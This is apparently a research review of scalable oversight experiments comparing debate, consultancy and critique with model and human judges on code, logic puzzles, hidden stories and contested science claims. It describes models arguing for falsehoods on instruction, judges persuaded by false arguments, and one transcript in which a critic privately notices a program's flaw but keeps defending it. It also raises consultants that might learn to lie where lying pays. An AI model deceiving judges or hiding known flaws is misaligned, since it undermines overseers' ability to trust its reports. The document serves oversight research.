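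The experiment does not settle Roger's dispute with Khan. Roger had put a 70% probability on open consultancy beating both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY if the consultant was trained to convince the judge. The consultants in this experiment had no such training, and they defended Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answer rather than choosing the side that was easier to argue. The results therefore cannot show whether a consultant rewarded for persuading the judge would learn to argue for the correct answer.

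### Does the truth pay?

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, try to measure that incentive directly. They argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare procedures, and illustrate this with a procedure they call OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore have scored just as high, better than many real procedures, while providing no oversight.

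Their alternative, the agent score difference, is how much better a speaker does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The researchers run the procedure twice on the same question, once with each instruction, and record the probability that the judge gives to the speaker's answer each time:

agent score difference = log(probability when arguing for the truth) − log(probability when arguing for the falsehood).

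In consultancy, the two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they don't have to add up to 1. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, they add up to 1 because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored. The table shows four cases. The consultancy figures come from an example by Sudhir and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Procedure | Speaker argues for the truth | Speaker argues for the falsehood | Agent score difference |
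|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Consultancy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Judge ignores the speaker | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Debate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |

OpenTrust gets zero because the speaker receives the full reward whatever it argues, however accurate the judge is with an honest model. With assigned answers, the consultancy in the second row would give 50% accuracy because the judge believes the case for either answer, yet the speaker is rewarded slightly more for arguing for the truth. In the third row, the judge starts out 70% sure of the right answer and ignores all arguments. This gives the speaker a stronger incentive to tell the truth than the consultancy does, where a persuasive speaker can raise the judge's confidence in either answer. In a debate, raising the judge's confidence in one answer must lower it in the other.

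Sudhir and colleagues compared debate and consultancy on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The speakers were versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek V3, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate gave the largest agent score difference. Consultancy did worse than the judge alone and worse than showing the judge a single one-sided argument with no conversation. The researchers infer that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The single one-sided argument, which they use as a simple model of RLHF, did not beat the judge alone either.

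The results support debate more strongly than its victories over assigned consultancy did, because the measure does not depend on how often the speaker chooses the truth. But the demonstration was small, with one judge and easy problems. The speakers also argued for falsehoods on instruction, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might do it better. Even if telling the truth is rewarded more on average, a consultant that could recognise the questions where lying is rewarded more would still have reason to lie on them.

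### Beating consultancy and beating critique

Like debate, critique gives the judge an opposing argument, and that alone may explain debate's lead over consultancy. In the example of the faulty list function, a single message from a critic could have supplied the test that the consultant left out.

Making consultancy a stronger baseline does not remove this ambiguity. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the consultant wrote and defended its own answer, so it was never forced to argue for a wrong one. Debate still beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 for three of five pairs of speaker and judge models, and made almost no difference for the other two. Assigning wrong answers cannot explain these gains, but the debates added both a critic and replies, so either could have contributed. Kenton and colleagues and Sudhir and colleagues also did not include a one-step critique in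 their comparisons.

Even if debate beats consultancy, critique might not. When the answer is right, a consultant supports it, while a critic may raise a false objection that the judge believes. Judges could therefore be more accurate with an open consultant that is usually right than with a critic that often invents flaws. Debate might beat both if the answer's author can refute the invented flaws.

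## Do rebuttals add anything to the first critique?

Rebuttals added almost nothing in the experiments that test their effect most directly. Elasky and colleagues had model judges assess the same answers twice, once with a full debate and once with only the critic's opening. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, the judges gave the same verdict both times in 94% to 99% of cases. Arnesen and colleagues reached a similar result with debates about hidden stories. But all the judges were models, and in most of Elasky and colleagues' debates the two sides agreed, which left little to rebut.

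### Taking the rebuttals out

In these debates, the proposer and critic are copies of the same model. The critic opens, then both speak simultaneously for two rounds. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the answer throughout, then labels the answer right or wrong.

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge four different amounts of material:

- the answer alone, which they call openings-only consultancy
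- the answer and the proposer's speeches in its defence (open consultancy)
- the answer and the critic's opening (openings-only debate, in effect a one-step critique)
- the answer, the critic's opening and both sides' speeches (full debate)

All four versions generally contained the same answer, so a difference in the verdicts reflects the added text, not the quality of the answer.

The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests for correctness. The logic tasks were the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new grid without mistakes. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how many points of macro-F1 the judge gained from debate and from the critic's opening.

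| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Full debate compared with open consultancy | Critic's opening compared with answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
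| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, and the differences in the last two are not. The experiment could have missed a gain of less than about 3 to 5 points in those two pairings. For the first pairing, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.66 with the answer alone, 0.69 with the proposer's defence, 0.85 with the critic's opening and 0.83 with the full debate.

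The individual verdicts are stronger evidence than these averages, because rebuttals can correct an error only by changing a verdict. They changed one of Gemini 3 Flash's 120 verdicts, seven of Claude Opus 4.5's 119, and 36 of Qwen3.5-35B's 976. Even if every change had been a correction, the error rates would have fallen by only 0.8, 5.9 and 3.7 percentage points. The changes nearly cancelled out. The two logic judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, each made one fewer error, and Qwen3.5-35B made about eight more.

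Rebuttals had a larger effect on the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. They changed 132 of its 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejection to acceptance. It rejected fewer right answers (7.5% of all verdicts, down from 11.4%), as the theory of extra turns predicts, but it accepted more wrong ones (14.9%, up from 11.1%). The total number of errors hardly changed, so a developer who considers accepting wrong answers the more harmful error would prefer the verdicts without rebuttals.

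### What the critic's opening changed

Debate helped mostly by making judges accept fewer wrong answers. The share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell from 16.0% with consultancy to 8.7% with debate for Qwen3.5-35B, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. About a quarter of the answers that Qwen3.5-35B judged were wrong, so it accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers with consultancy and a third with debate. The share of verdicts that rejected a right answer changed by less than three points for all three judges.

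A proposer's own defence had more mixed effects. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the answers to the logic puzzles, it rejected a right answer in 21.0% of its verdicts and accepted a wrong one in 16.0%. When it also saw the proposer's defence, wrongful rejections fell to 2.5% but wrongful acceptances rose to 27.7%. Reading an explanation of the supposed rule made the model more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right.

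With the critic's opening instead, the two figures were 0.8% and 19.2%. The critic therefore helped this judge mainly by agreeing with correct answers that the judge could not confirm alone. A critic that must always object, like the one Saunders and colleagues trained, could not have helped this way.

Giving the judge more one-sided argument did not work as well as debate. In a preliminary test on the code problems, two consultants independently wrote and defended their own answers, and the judge labelled both. With two consultants instead of one, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717 for the larger Qwen pairing, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and fell from 0.694 to 0.638 for the smaller one (p = 0.003). The larger pairing scored 0.83 with debate, so the extra computation for a second speaker does not explain debate's lead with that pairing.

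Those two consultants could both propose the same answer, whereas in Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy the consultants always argue for opposite answers. The test therefore shows that a second advocate does not replace a critic, but it provides little evidence about how judges would do with two opposing cases.

The size of debate's lead also depended on how well the judge did without a critic. Elasky and colleagues originally told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to trace the program independently. When they removed these and similar instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score with debate hardly changed. Debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and they consider the smaller figure more reliable. They did not repeat the logic puzzles with simpler instructions, so debate's leads of 14.0 and 15.7 points there might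 shrink too.

Debate's lead over consultancy shrank further with a stronger judge. When Qwen3.5-122B was the judge as well as the debaters, debate won by 3.3 points under the original instructions and by 1.9 under the simpler ones, which was no longer significant. The critic's opening still improved on the answer alone, by 4.6 and 5.7 points respectively, so a single critique helped a little even when the judge was as capable as the critic.

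### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone, and their accuracy rose to between 76% and 91% when they only had to classify an answer. But this did not guarantee that debate would help. It did not help in two of the five pairings, where the judge could already classify answers about as well as the critic could. In the other three, judges who saw the critic's opening or the full debate scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1.

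To find out whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program or deriving the puzzle's rule. The table shows how often judges had done such work when their verdicts were correct.

| Judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
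| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. In one of their debates, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly replied that the program had a special case for zero and accepted it with 99% confidence. Both judges checked more often after a full debate than after the critic's opening alone, so rebuttals may have made them more careful, but their scores did not improve.

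The percentages are approximate because a single model did the reviewing and nobody compared its labels with a person's. It also gave nearly perfect marks to Claude Opus 4.5, a judge from its own family. The sharp drops for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B are more convincing, since a reviewer that was always too generous or too strict would affect every column alike.

The evidence for the two conditions is also limited because both failed in the same two pairings. None of the five pairings tested a judge that checks carefully with a critic no better than the judge, or a better critic with a judge that does not check. The pairings where debate helped included the most capable models, so general ability could explain some of the pattern. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' own summary, describes the conditions as a good explanation of these results rather than an established law.

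A judge might score well without checking the critique. If the critic is honest and more accurate than the judge, a judge who simply copies the critic's opinion will also score higher. A developer could then drop the judge and use the critic's opinion as the label. The reason to keep a judge is that it might catch a bad critique, but these experiments contained few bad critiques.

### A flaw that came to light late

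One debate in the appendix concerns a program that is given two numbers, n and s, and must arrange n nodes in a tree so that the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. A node's subtree consists of that node and everything below it. If no such tree exists, the program must print "No".

The proposer's program rejected a total of subtree sizes, s, as too small only if s was less than the number of nodes, n. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, because the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one. With three nodes the total is at least 5, but the program would report that it had built a tree with a total of 3.

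When the judge saw only the answer, it retraced the sample inputs and accepted this program. After the debate, it rejected the program, using the case of three nodes and a total of 3. Elasky and colleagues present this as a success for the critic, which they say argued from the minimum of 2n − 1. *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives the same account.

The complete transcript, printed later in the same paper, does not fit that description. In its opening speech, the critic agrees with the program. It even tests two nodes with a total of 2 and approves the result, although the only possible two-node tree has a total of 3. The correct minimum first appears in the critic's next speech, in private reasoning that the model seems to have printed by mistake. There the critic works out that the program may fail, recalls its instruction not to change position, and decides to keep defending the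 program.

The most useful message in this debate therefore came after the opening, and by accident. A judge who saw only the opening would have read an endorsement of a faulty program. One transcript does not outweigh the comparison of nearly a thousand verdicts, but it shows a drawback of fixing the debaters' positions. A critic that notices a flaw on its second look cannot openly report it, so these debates probably understate how much a further turn could help.

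### Why the rebuttals had so little to do

The critic agreed with the proposer in at least two-thirds of the debates in every pairing, and in about four-fifths of those between copies of gpt-oss-120B. Once both sides endorse an answer, neither has any reason to attack it, and further rounds mostly repeat the endorsement. In 7% to 20% of debates, depending on the pairing, both sides endorsed a wrong answer.

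Rebuttals are most obviously useful when the critic raises a false objection. That happened in only one or two of the logic debates for each pairing, and in 3.5% of the code debates judged by Qwen3.5-35B. Even perfect replies to all of these objections could have improved the scores very little. The critic raised false objections most often when Qwen3-4B was the judge, in 10.7% of debates, and rebuttals rescued more right answers in that pairing than in any other.

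Elasky and colleagues suggest that false objections were more common on code because a mistaken account of what a program does can sound convincing to a judge who cannot run it. A made-up rule for a logic puzzle is harder to defend because the judge can check it against several worked examples.

Even when the proposer had a good reply, the critic did not always accept it. In one programming debate, the critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that reduces a counter, so it predicted the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated the same trace. In a logic debate, another critic worked out the correct rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic stood by its objection. The judge could have settled either dispute by checking the program or the grid, without any reply from the proposer.

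A longer exchange can also end with a worse verdict. In some code debates, both sides correctly said that the program worked, and the judge agreed after the openings but rejected the program after the full debate. In these cases the judge tended to invent a counterexample. It rejected one program because an instruction would supposedly overwrite the last item in a list, although the previous line prevented this. Full debate scored slightly below openings-only debate for Qwen3.5-35B, but the simpler instructions to the judge removed the difference.

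### Replies about a hidden story

Arnesen and colleagues studied a setting in which replies might matter more, because the judge could not see the story the debaters were arguing about. They also trained the debaters to win, starting with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model. They first trained it to imitate speeches from earlier debates, then had it debate copies of itself. At each of its turns, one debater wrote two speeches, and the debate continued from both. At the end of each continuation, a judge model estimated how likely that debater's answer was to be right. Training then made the debater more likely to produce the speech that led to the higher estimate.

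Consultants had similar training but no opponent. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. They trained it partly because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of the consultants were defending the right answer. The researchers tested the trained models on 433 of the harder QuALITY questions.

| Procedure | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
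|---|---|---|
| Single assigned consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case in a separate session | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, with no replies | 75% |
| Two-turn debate | Both cases, with replies | 77% |

Debate beats single consultancy by nine points, and seven of those can therefore be gained without rebuttals. Four come from scoring both sides separately, and three come from letting the judge compare them.

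The last two points may not come from replies either, because the speakers in double consultancy had trained without an opponent. One-turn debates isolate the effect of training. The debaters speak at the same time, so neither has read the other's case. The judge therefore receives two independent cases, as in double consultancy, and the two setups differ only in how the speakers learned to argue.

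At the start of training, judges were equally accurate with debaters and consultants. In the second half, they were more accurate with debaters, and the difference was significant except in the comparison with the final consultant. Competition during training seems to have produced better opening speeches. One-turn and two-turn debates also gave about the same accuracy. Together, these findings suggest that judges gained little or nothing from reading the rebuttals.

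The rebuttals may have been poor. In a debate about why a family was travelling together, one debater said that they were missionaries and the other that they wanted to make money. Both began their second speech by claiming that the opponent's argument was "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. A judge who cannot read the story learns little when both sides make the same accusation. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether debaters were failing to refute each other or the judge was failing to use their refutations.

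Replies may help more on difficult questions. The researchers divided the questions by whether their debating model chose to defend the right answer before self-play. When it did, the judge scored 82.5% with debate and 82.2% with double consultancy. When it didn't, the judge scored 65.7% with debate and 62.0% with double consultancy. We can't attribute this 3.7-point gap to replies alone, because the speakers' training also differed.

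### Letting the speakers change their minds

Later turns can add more if the speakers are allowed to concede. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure in which two models begin with different answers and look for the specific point on which they disagree. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% of the time with a standard debate, in which the models could not change their answers.

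This use of replies differs from the one in debate theory. Much of the gain should come from the speakers settling the dispute themselves, which leaves the judge to confirm a shared answer. Jiang and colleagues show that when the speakers usually reach agreement, accuracy depends mainly on them and much less on the judge's ability. But the speakers can also agree on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that both speakers are trying to find the truth, and acknowledge that a dishonest speaker would be a problem for their procedure as well as for debate. The comparison is also between two multi-turn procedures, so it does not measure how much either adds to a single critique.

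### The missing comparison with people

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that gave people a critique, a consultancy and a full debate on the same items. Carro and colleagues had people judge debates and used consultancy as a baseline, but debate adds both an opposing voice and replies, so the comparison can't separate their effects. *Confirmation bias* describes a design that could be adapted, in which some participants have only an open consultant and others also get another form of help. That help could be a critique for one group and a critique with a reply for another.

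The closest evidence from human judges is the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, in which counter-arguments did not make judges more accurate. But the opening arguments had not helped those judges either, so we can't tell from this study whether counter-arguments add anything when the first critique does help.

The choice of tasks also limits the result. Elasky and colleagues kept to problems with reliable answer keys after debates on other material had gone badly. In their earlier work on BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks, the judge accepted 90% of wrong answers with debate and 30% when it saw only the answer. They blamed ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and an automated review later found problems with 57% of the tasks. Excluding such tasks makes the scores easier to trust, but it also removes cases where replies could help, since a proposer accused of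 an error could explain how it had interpreted an ambiguous request.

The debates also had only two rounds, so nobody could answer anything said in the second. The judges' scores therefore cannot show whether a longer debate would have exposed more errors.

The critic's honesty may be a more important limit than any of these. The critic was free to agree with the answer and was not trained to deceive, so it had little reason to invent flaws. This is partly why it made few false objections, which left the proposers few to answer. If a critic had learned to make convincing false objections, no one could answer them in a one-step critique. An experiment on whether replies help against such a critic would have to include many false objections, just as assigned consultancy includes many wrong answers, and compare the verdicts with and without a reply from the answer's author.

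## Do debate and consultancy correct people's mistaken beliefs?

Debate and consultancy both correct some mistaken beliefs, and they did so about equally often in the two experiments that allow a comparison. People were more accurate after debate than after consultancy mainly because debate seldom led them to abandon correct beliefs, whereas consultants assigned to the wrong answer often did. The hidden-story experiments could not show this difference because people have no firm beliefs about a story they have not read.

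### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim, on ten topics that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing. Each false claim fits a broader mistaken belief about its topic. For example, one pair is about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true claim is that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable. People who think that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false claim.

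The researchers analysed answers from 507 people across five experiments. Participants first gave their view of the general topic, then chose between two specific claims and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the main debate experiment, they then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In the consultancy experiment, they questioned a single copy defending an assigned claim. In both experiments, participants then chose between the claims again.

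Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate (p = .028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The debate readers who started with a mistaken view of the general topic gained most, going from 20% to 44%, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

Another 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. After the debate about policy in the 1970s, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, and Carro and colleagues infer that the benefit of debate carries over to related claims. The evidence for this is weak, since these readers may have done no better than guessing (95% interval 49% to 67%).

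The rules of the debate also made transfer easier. Each debater had to argue from the general view behind its claim, so the dishonest debater in the supersonic debate had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. Its opponent pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. A reader who remembers that can answer both questions. If the dishonest debater had been allowed a subtler defence, the reader might have learned less that applied to other questions.

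### Is debate's gain larger than consultancy's?

A significant gain in one group and no significant gain in another does not show that the groups differ significantly. These two groups also started ten points apart in accuracy, with the debate readers below 50%. Guessing at random the second time would have raised the debate readers' expected accuracy by almost nine points.

Carro and colleagues do not report a direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. The last column below gives approximate intervals calculated for this report from the group sizes and the share of people who changed their answers, both of which are in the paper's appendix.

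| Measure | Debate | Consultancy | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 57.6% | 48.8% | 8.9 points (−6 to 24) |
| Change in accuracy | +16.3 points | −2.5 points | 18.8 points (2 to 36) |
| Final accuracy if half of each group had started out right | 62.3% | 48.6% | 13.8 points (0.3 to 27) |

The third row is probably the fairest comparison, because it applies each procedure's rates of correcting wrong answers and overturning right ones to groups with the same starting point. Debate does better, but its advantage could be anything from negligible to very large.

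More data from the same study make debate's lead over consultancy look smaller. Two other groups, totalling 232 people, read debates alone before discussing them. When these people are included, debate readers' accuracy rose from 48.5% before reading to 58.6% after. Of the 83 who changed their answer, 58 moved to the right one, so reading a debate almost certainly helped. But debate's lead in final accuracy is then about 10 points, with an interval from −2 to 22. An experiment comparing only final accuracy would need roughly 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size.

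Consultancy and debate also differed in ways unrelated to whether there was an opponent. People questioned the consultant themselves but only read the debates, and average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate experiment.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

A larger study had similar results. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges had mainstream views of the pandemic and half had sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, with reference sources to cite. Sessions lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions in both debate and consultancy. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each.

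| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). Debate's advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, though the latter was not significant. Rahman and colleagues emphasise the benefit to mainstream judges, but debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. The advantage differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The difference in advantage may be due to chance, since a direct test of whether the advantage depended on the judge's views was not significant (p = 0.13).

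The sceptical judges were also almost as accurate as the mainstream ones initially. Someone's general attitude to the pandemic is a poor predictor of whether they will be right about a specific claim. For example, a person who trusts masks may still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The study therefore shows that debate works for people with opposing outlooks, but it tests less directly whether debate can correct a mistake that someone is committed to.

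### Correcting wrong beliefs and preserving right ones

Average accuracy reflects both how often people correct wrong answers and how often they abandon right ones. The table separates the two, using counts calculated from the percentages in both papers. For Carro and colleagues, it covers only the main debate experiment.

| Study | Procedure | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
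|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Debate did not correct more mistakes than consultancy in either study. Its advantage came from overturning far fewer right answers. The title of the paper by Carro and colleagues, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, is therefore slightly misleading, because people corrected their judgments at least as often after talking to a consultant who was wrong half the time.

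The sessions in which Rahman and colleagues had a consultant argue against the judge's first answer explain much of this. When the consultant was right and the judge wrong, judges switched to the right answer in 62 of 83 judgments (75%). When the consultant was wrong and the judge right, they switched to the wrong one in 71 of 140 (51%). Judges were therefore somewhat more likely to resist false arguments than true ones, but they still gave up a correct belief about half the time when nobody defended it.

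An honest consultant who contradicted a mistaken judge was more effective than a debate, which corrected 45% of mistakes. In a debate, one debater defends the truth but the other always defends the judge's mistake, which makes it easier to keep a mistaken belief. When a consultant defended the judge's mistake, only 17 of 90 judgments (19%) ended up right. Assigned consultancy includes both kinds of consultant, so its overall correction rate is close to debate's.

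People who were confident in a wrong answer were harder to correct. Debate corrected about 62% of wrong answers held with low confidence and 33% of those held with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 54% and 42%, respectively. These differences between debate and consultancy were not significant, so it is unclear whether debate is worse at correcting wrong answers held with high confidence. But debate overturned significantly fewer right answers than consultancy at every level of confidence.

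Recent research on persuasion suggests that it will be hard to keep judges from deferring to a lone advocate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that conversations with an AI moved people's views on British policy 8.2 points further, on a 100-point scale, than conversations with randomly chosen laypeople. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and telling them that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. The AI was arguing for the truth, so participants had good reason to be persuaded. Still, telling judges that a consultant has an assigned side may not be enough to make them resist it.

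*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models instructed to mislead people increased their belief in conspiracy theories, but that after an immediate correction of the false claims, participants typically believed the theory less than they had at the start. A correction may help a judge in a debate less, because the dishonest debater can dispute it and the judge may have no independent reason to trust either side.

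### When both sides sound convincing

Hearing both sides can also make people doubt a correct answer they would otherwise have accepted. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 crowdworkers and 200 claims that people had written to fool fact-checkers, half of them false. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, or two explanations side by side, one for the claim and one against it.

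The single explanation resembles open consultancy without questions, and the two-sided version resembles double consultancy. The verdict in ChatGPT's single explanation was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows participants' accuracy when that verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What participants saw | Claims where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Claims where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
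| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

People followed ChatGPT's convincing wrong explanations so readily that they did worse than people with no help. Adding the opposing case reduced this problem but lowered accuracy when ChatGPT was right. Because ChatGPT was usually right, two-sided explanations led to a calculated overall accuracy of about 69%, compared with 74% for the single explanation.

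One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. The explanation in favour repeated this ranking, while the explanation against gave his rank as fifth. Both cited Wikipedia. Readers with no source to check had no good way to choose between them, and some chose wrongly. When participants explained their decisions, 42% of the reasons concerned which side seemed stronger. A debate would let the honest side challenge the false ranking, but repeating that he ranks fifth would add little without a quotation the reader can trust.

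Reading the Wikipedia passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with about one minute for a single explanation. Overall accuracy was about the same, but people who read the passages did much better when ChatGPT was wrong. Giving people both the passages and the explanation did not significantly improve on the passages alone. On claims where ChatGPT was wrong, people with both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had only the passages.

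Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which sometimes exposed its wrong explanations by contradicting itself or arguing for the wrong side. Newer models should make fewer such slips, so their wrong explanations may be harder to spot. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) later found the same basic problem, with explanations making people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

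A debate between models can still mislead users who see only its outcome, because they are in much the same position as someone listening to a single consultant. *Beyond Detection* (2025) tested a fact-checking system in which several models debate a claim before the system gives the user a verdict and an explanation. When the verdict was wrong, the explanation made people less accurate in all four subject areas tested.

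### Confidence

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, but their accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

Verdicts given with more confidence after a debate were also more likely to be right. Among people who read debates in the main experiment and in the discussion groups, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75%, but only 28% of verdicts met the threshold. A developer could use the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, though about a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

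Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Their judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse. In both procedures, overconfidence was worst among judges who were more than 80% sure.

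### Panels of judges

Combining several people's verdicts increased the benefit of debate. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read a debate on the same subject into 72 panels of three, whose members never met. By majority vote, the panels were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, they were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Both gains were significant (p = .028).

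The panel members' own accuracy rose by 13 points, and the panels' accuracy by 19. But voting amplified shared misconceptions, as Voudouris had warned. Panels in which most members began with the wrong general view were right only 42% of the time after the debate, compared with 83% for panels in which most began with the right one. A developer cannot sort judges by whether they began with the right view when nobody knows the answer to the question.

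Discussing the debate after reading it did not measurably improve people's accuracy. People who talked it over in groups for three to ten minutes were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite claims. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence again rose by five points. On this evidence, voting is a better use of several judges' time than discussion, because it keeps their judgments independent and takes no extra conversation.

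### Why models are a poor substitute for human judges

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to eight AI models. The table compares each model's accuracy when it judged without an assigned belief with the accuracy of the people in the main debate experiment.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
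| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 63% | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 59% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

All the models had more knowledge of these topics than the people did. The larger models had little room to improve, and debate gave them a persuasive case against correct answers they could already give. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Consultancy was no better than debate for Claude Sonnet 4, lowering its accuracy from 84% to 77%.

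A more basic weakness of the small models was a strong bias toward whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 68% and 27%. Order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a particular view of each topic. When Claude Sonnet 4's assigned view was wrong, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. When its assigned view was right, its accuracy rose slightly after debate, from 91% to 93%, but fell from 92% to 75% after consultancy. Debate was better at correcting Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 4% to 20% when its assigned view was wrong.

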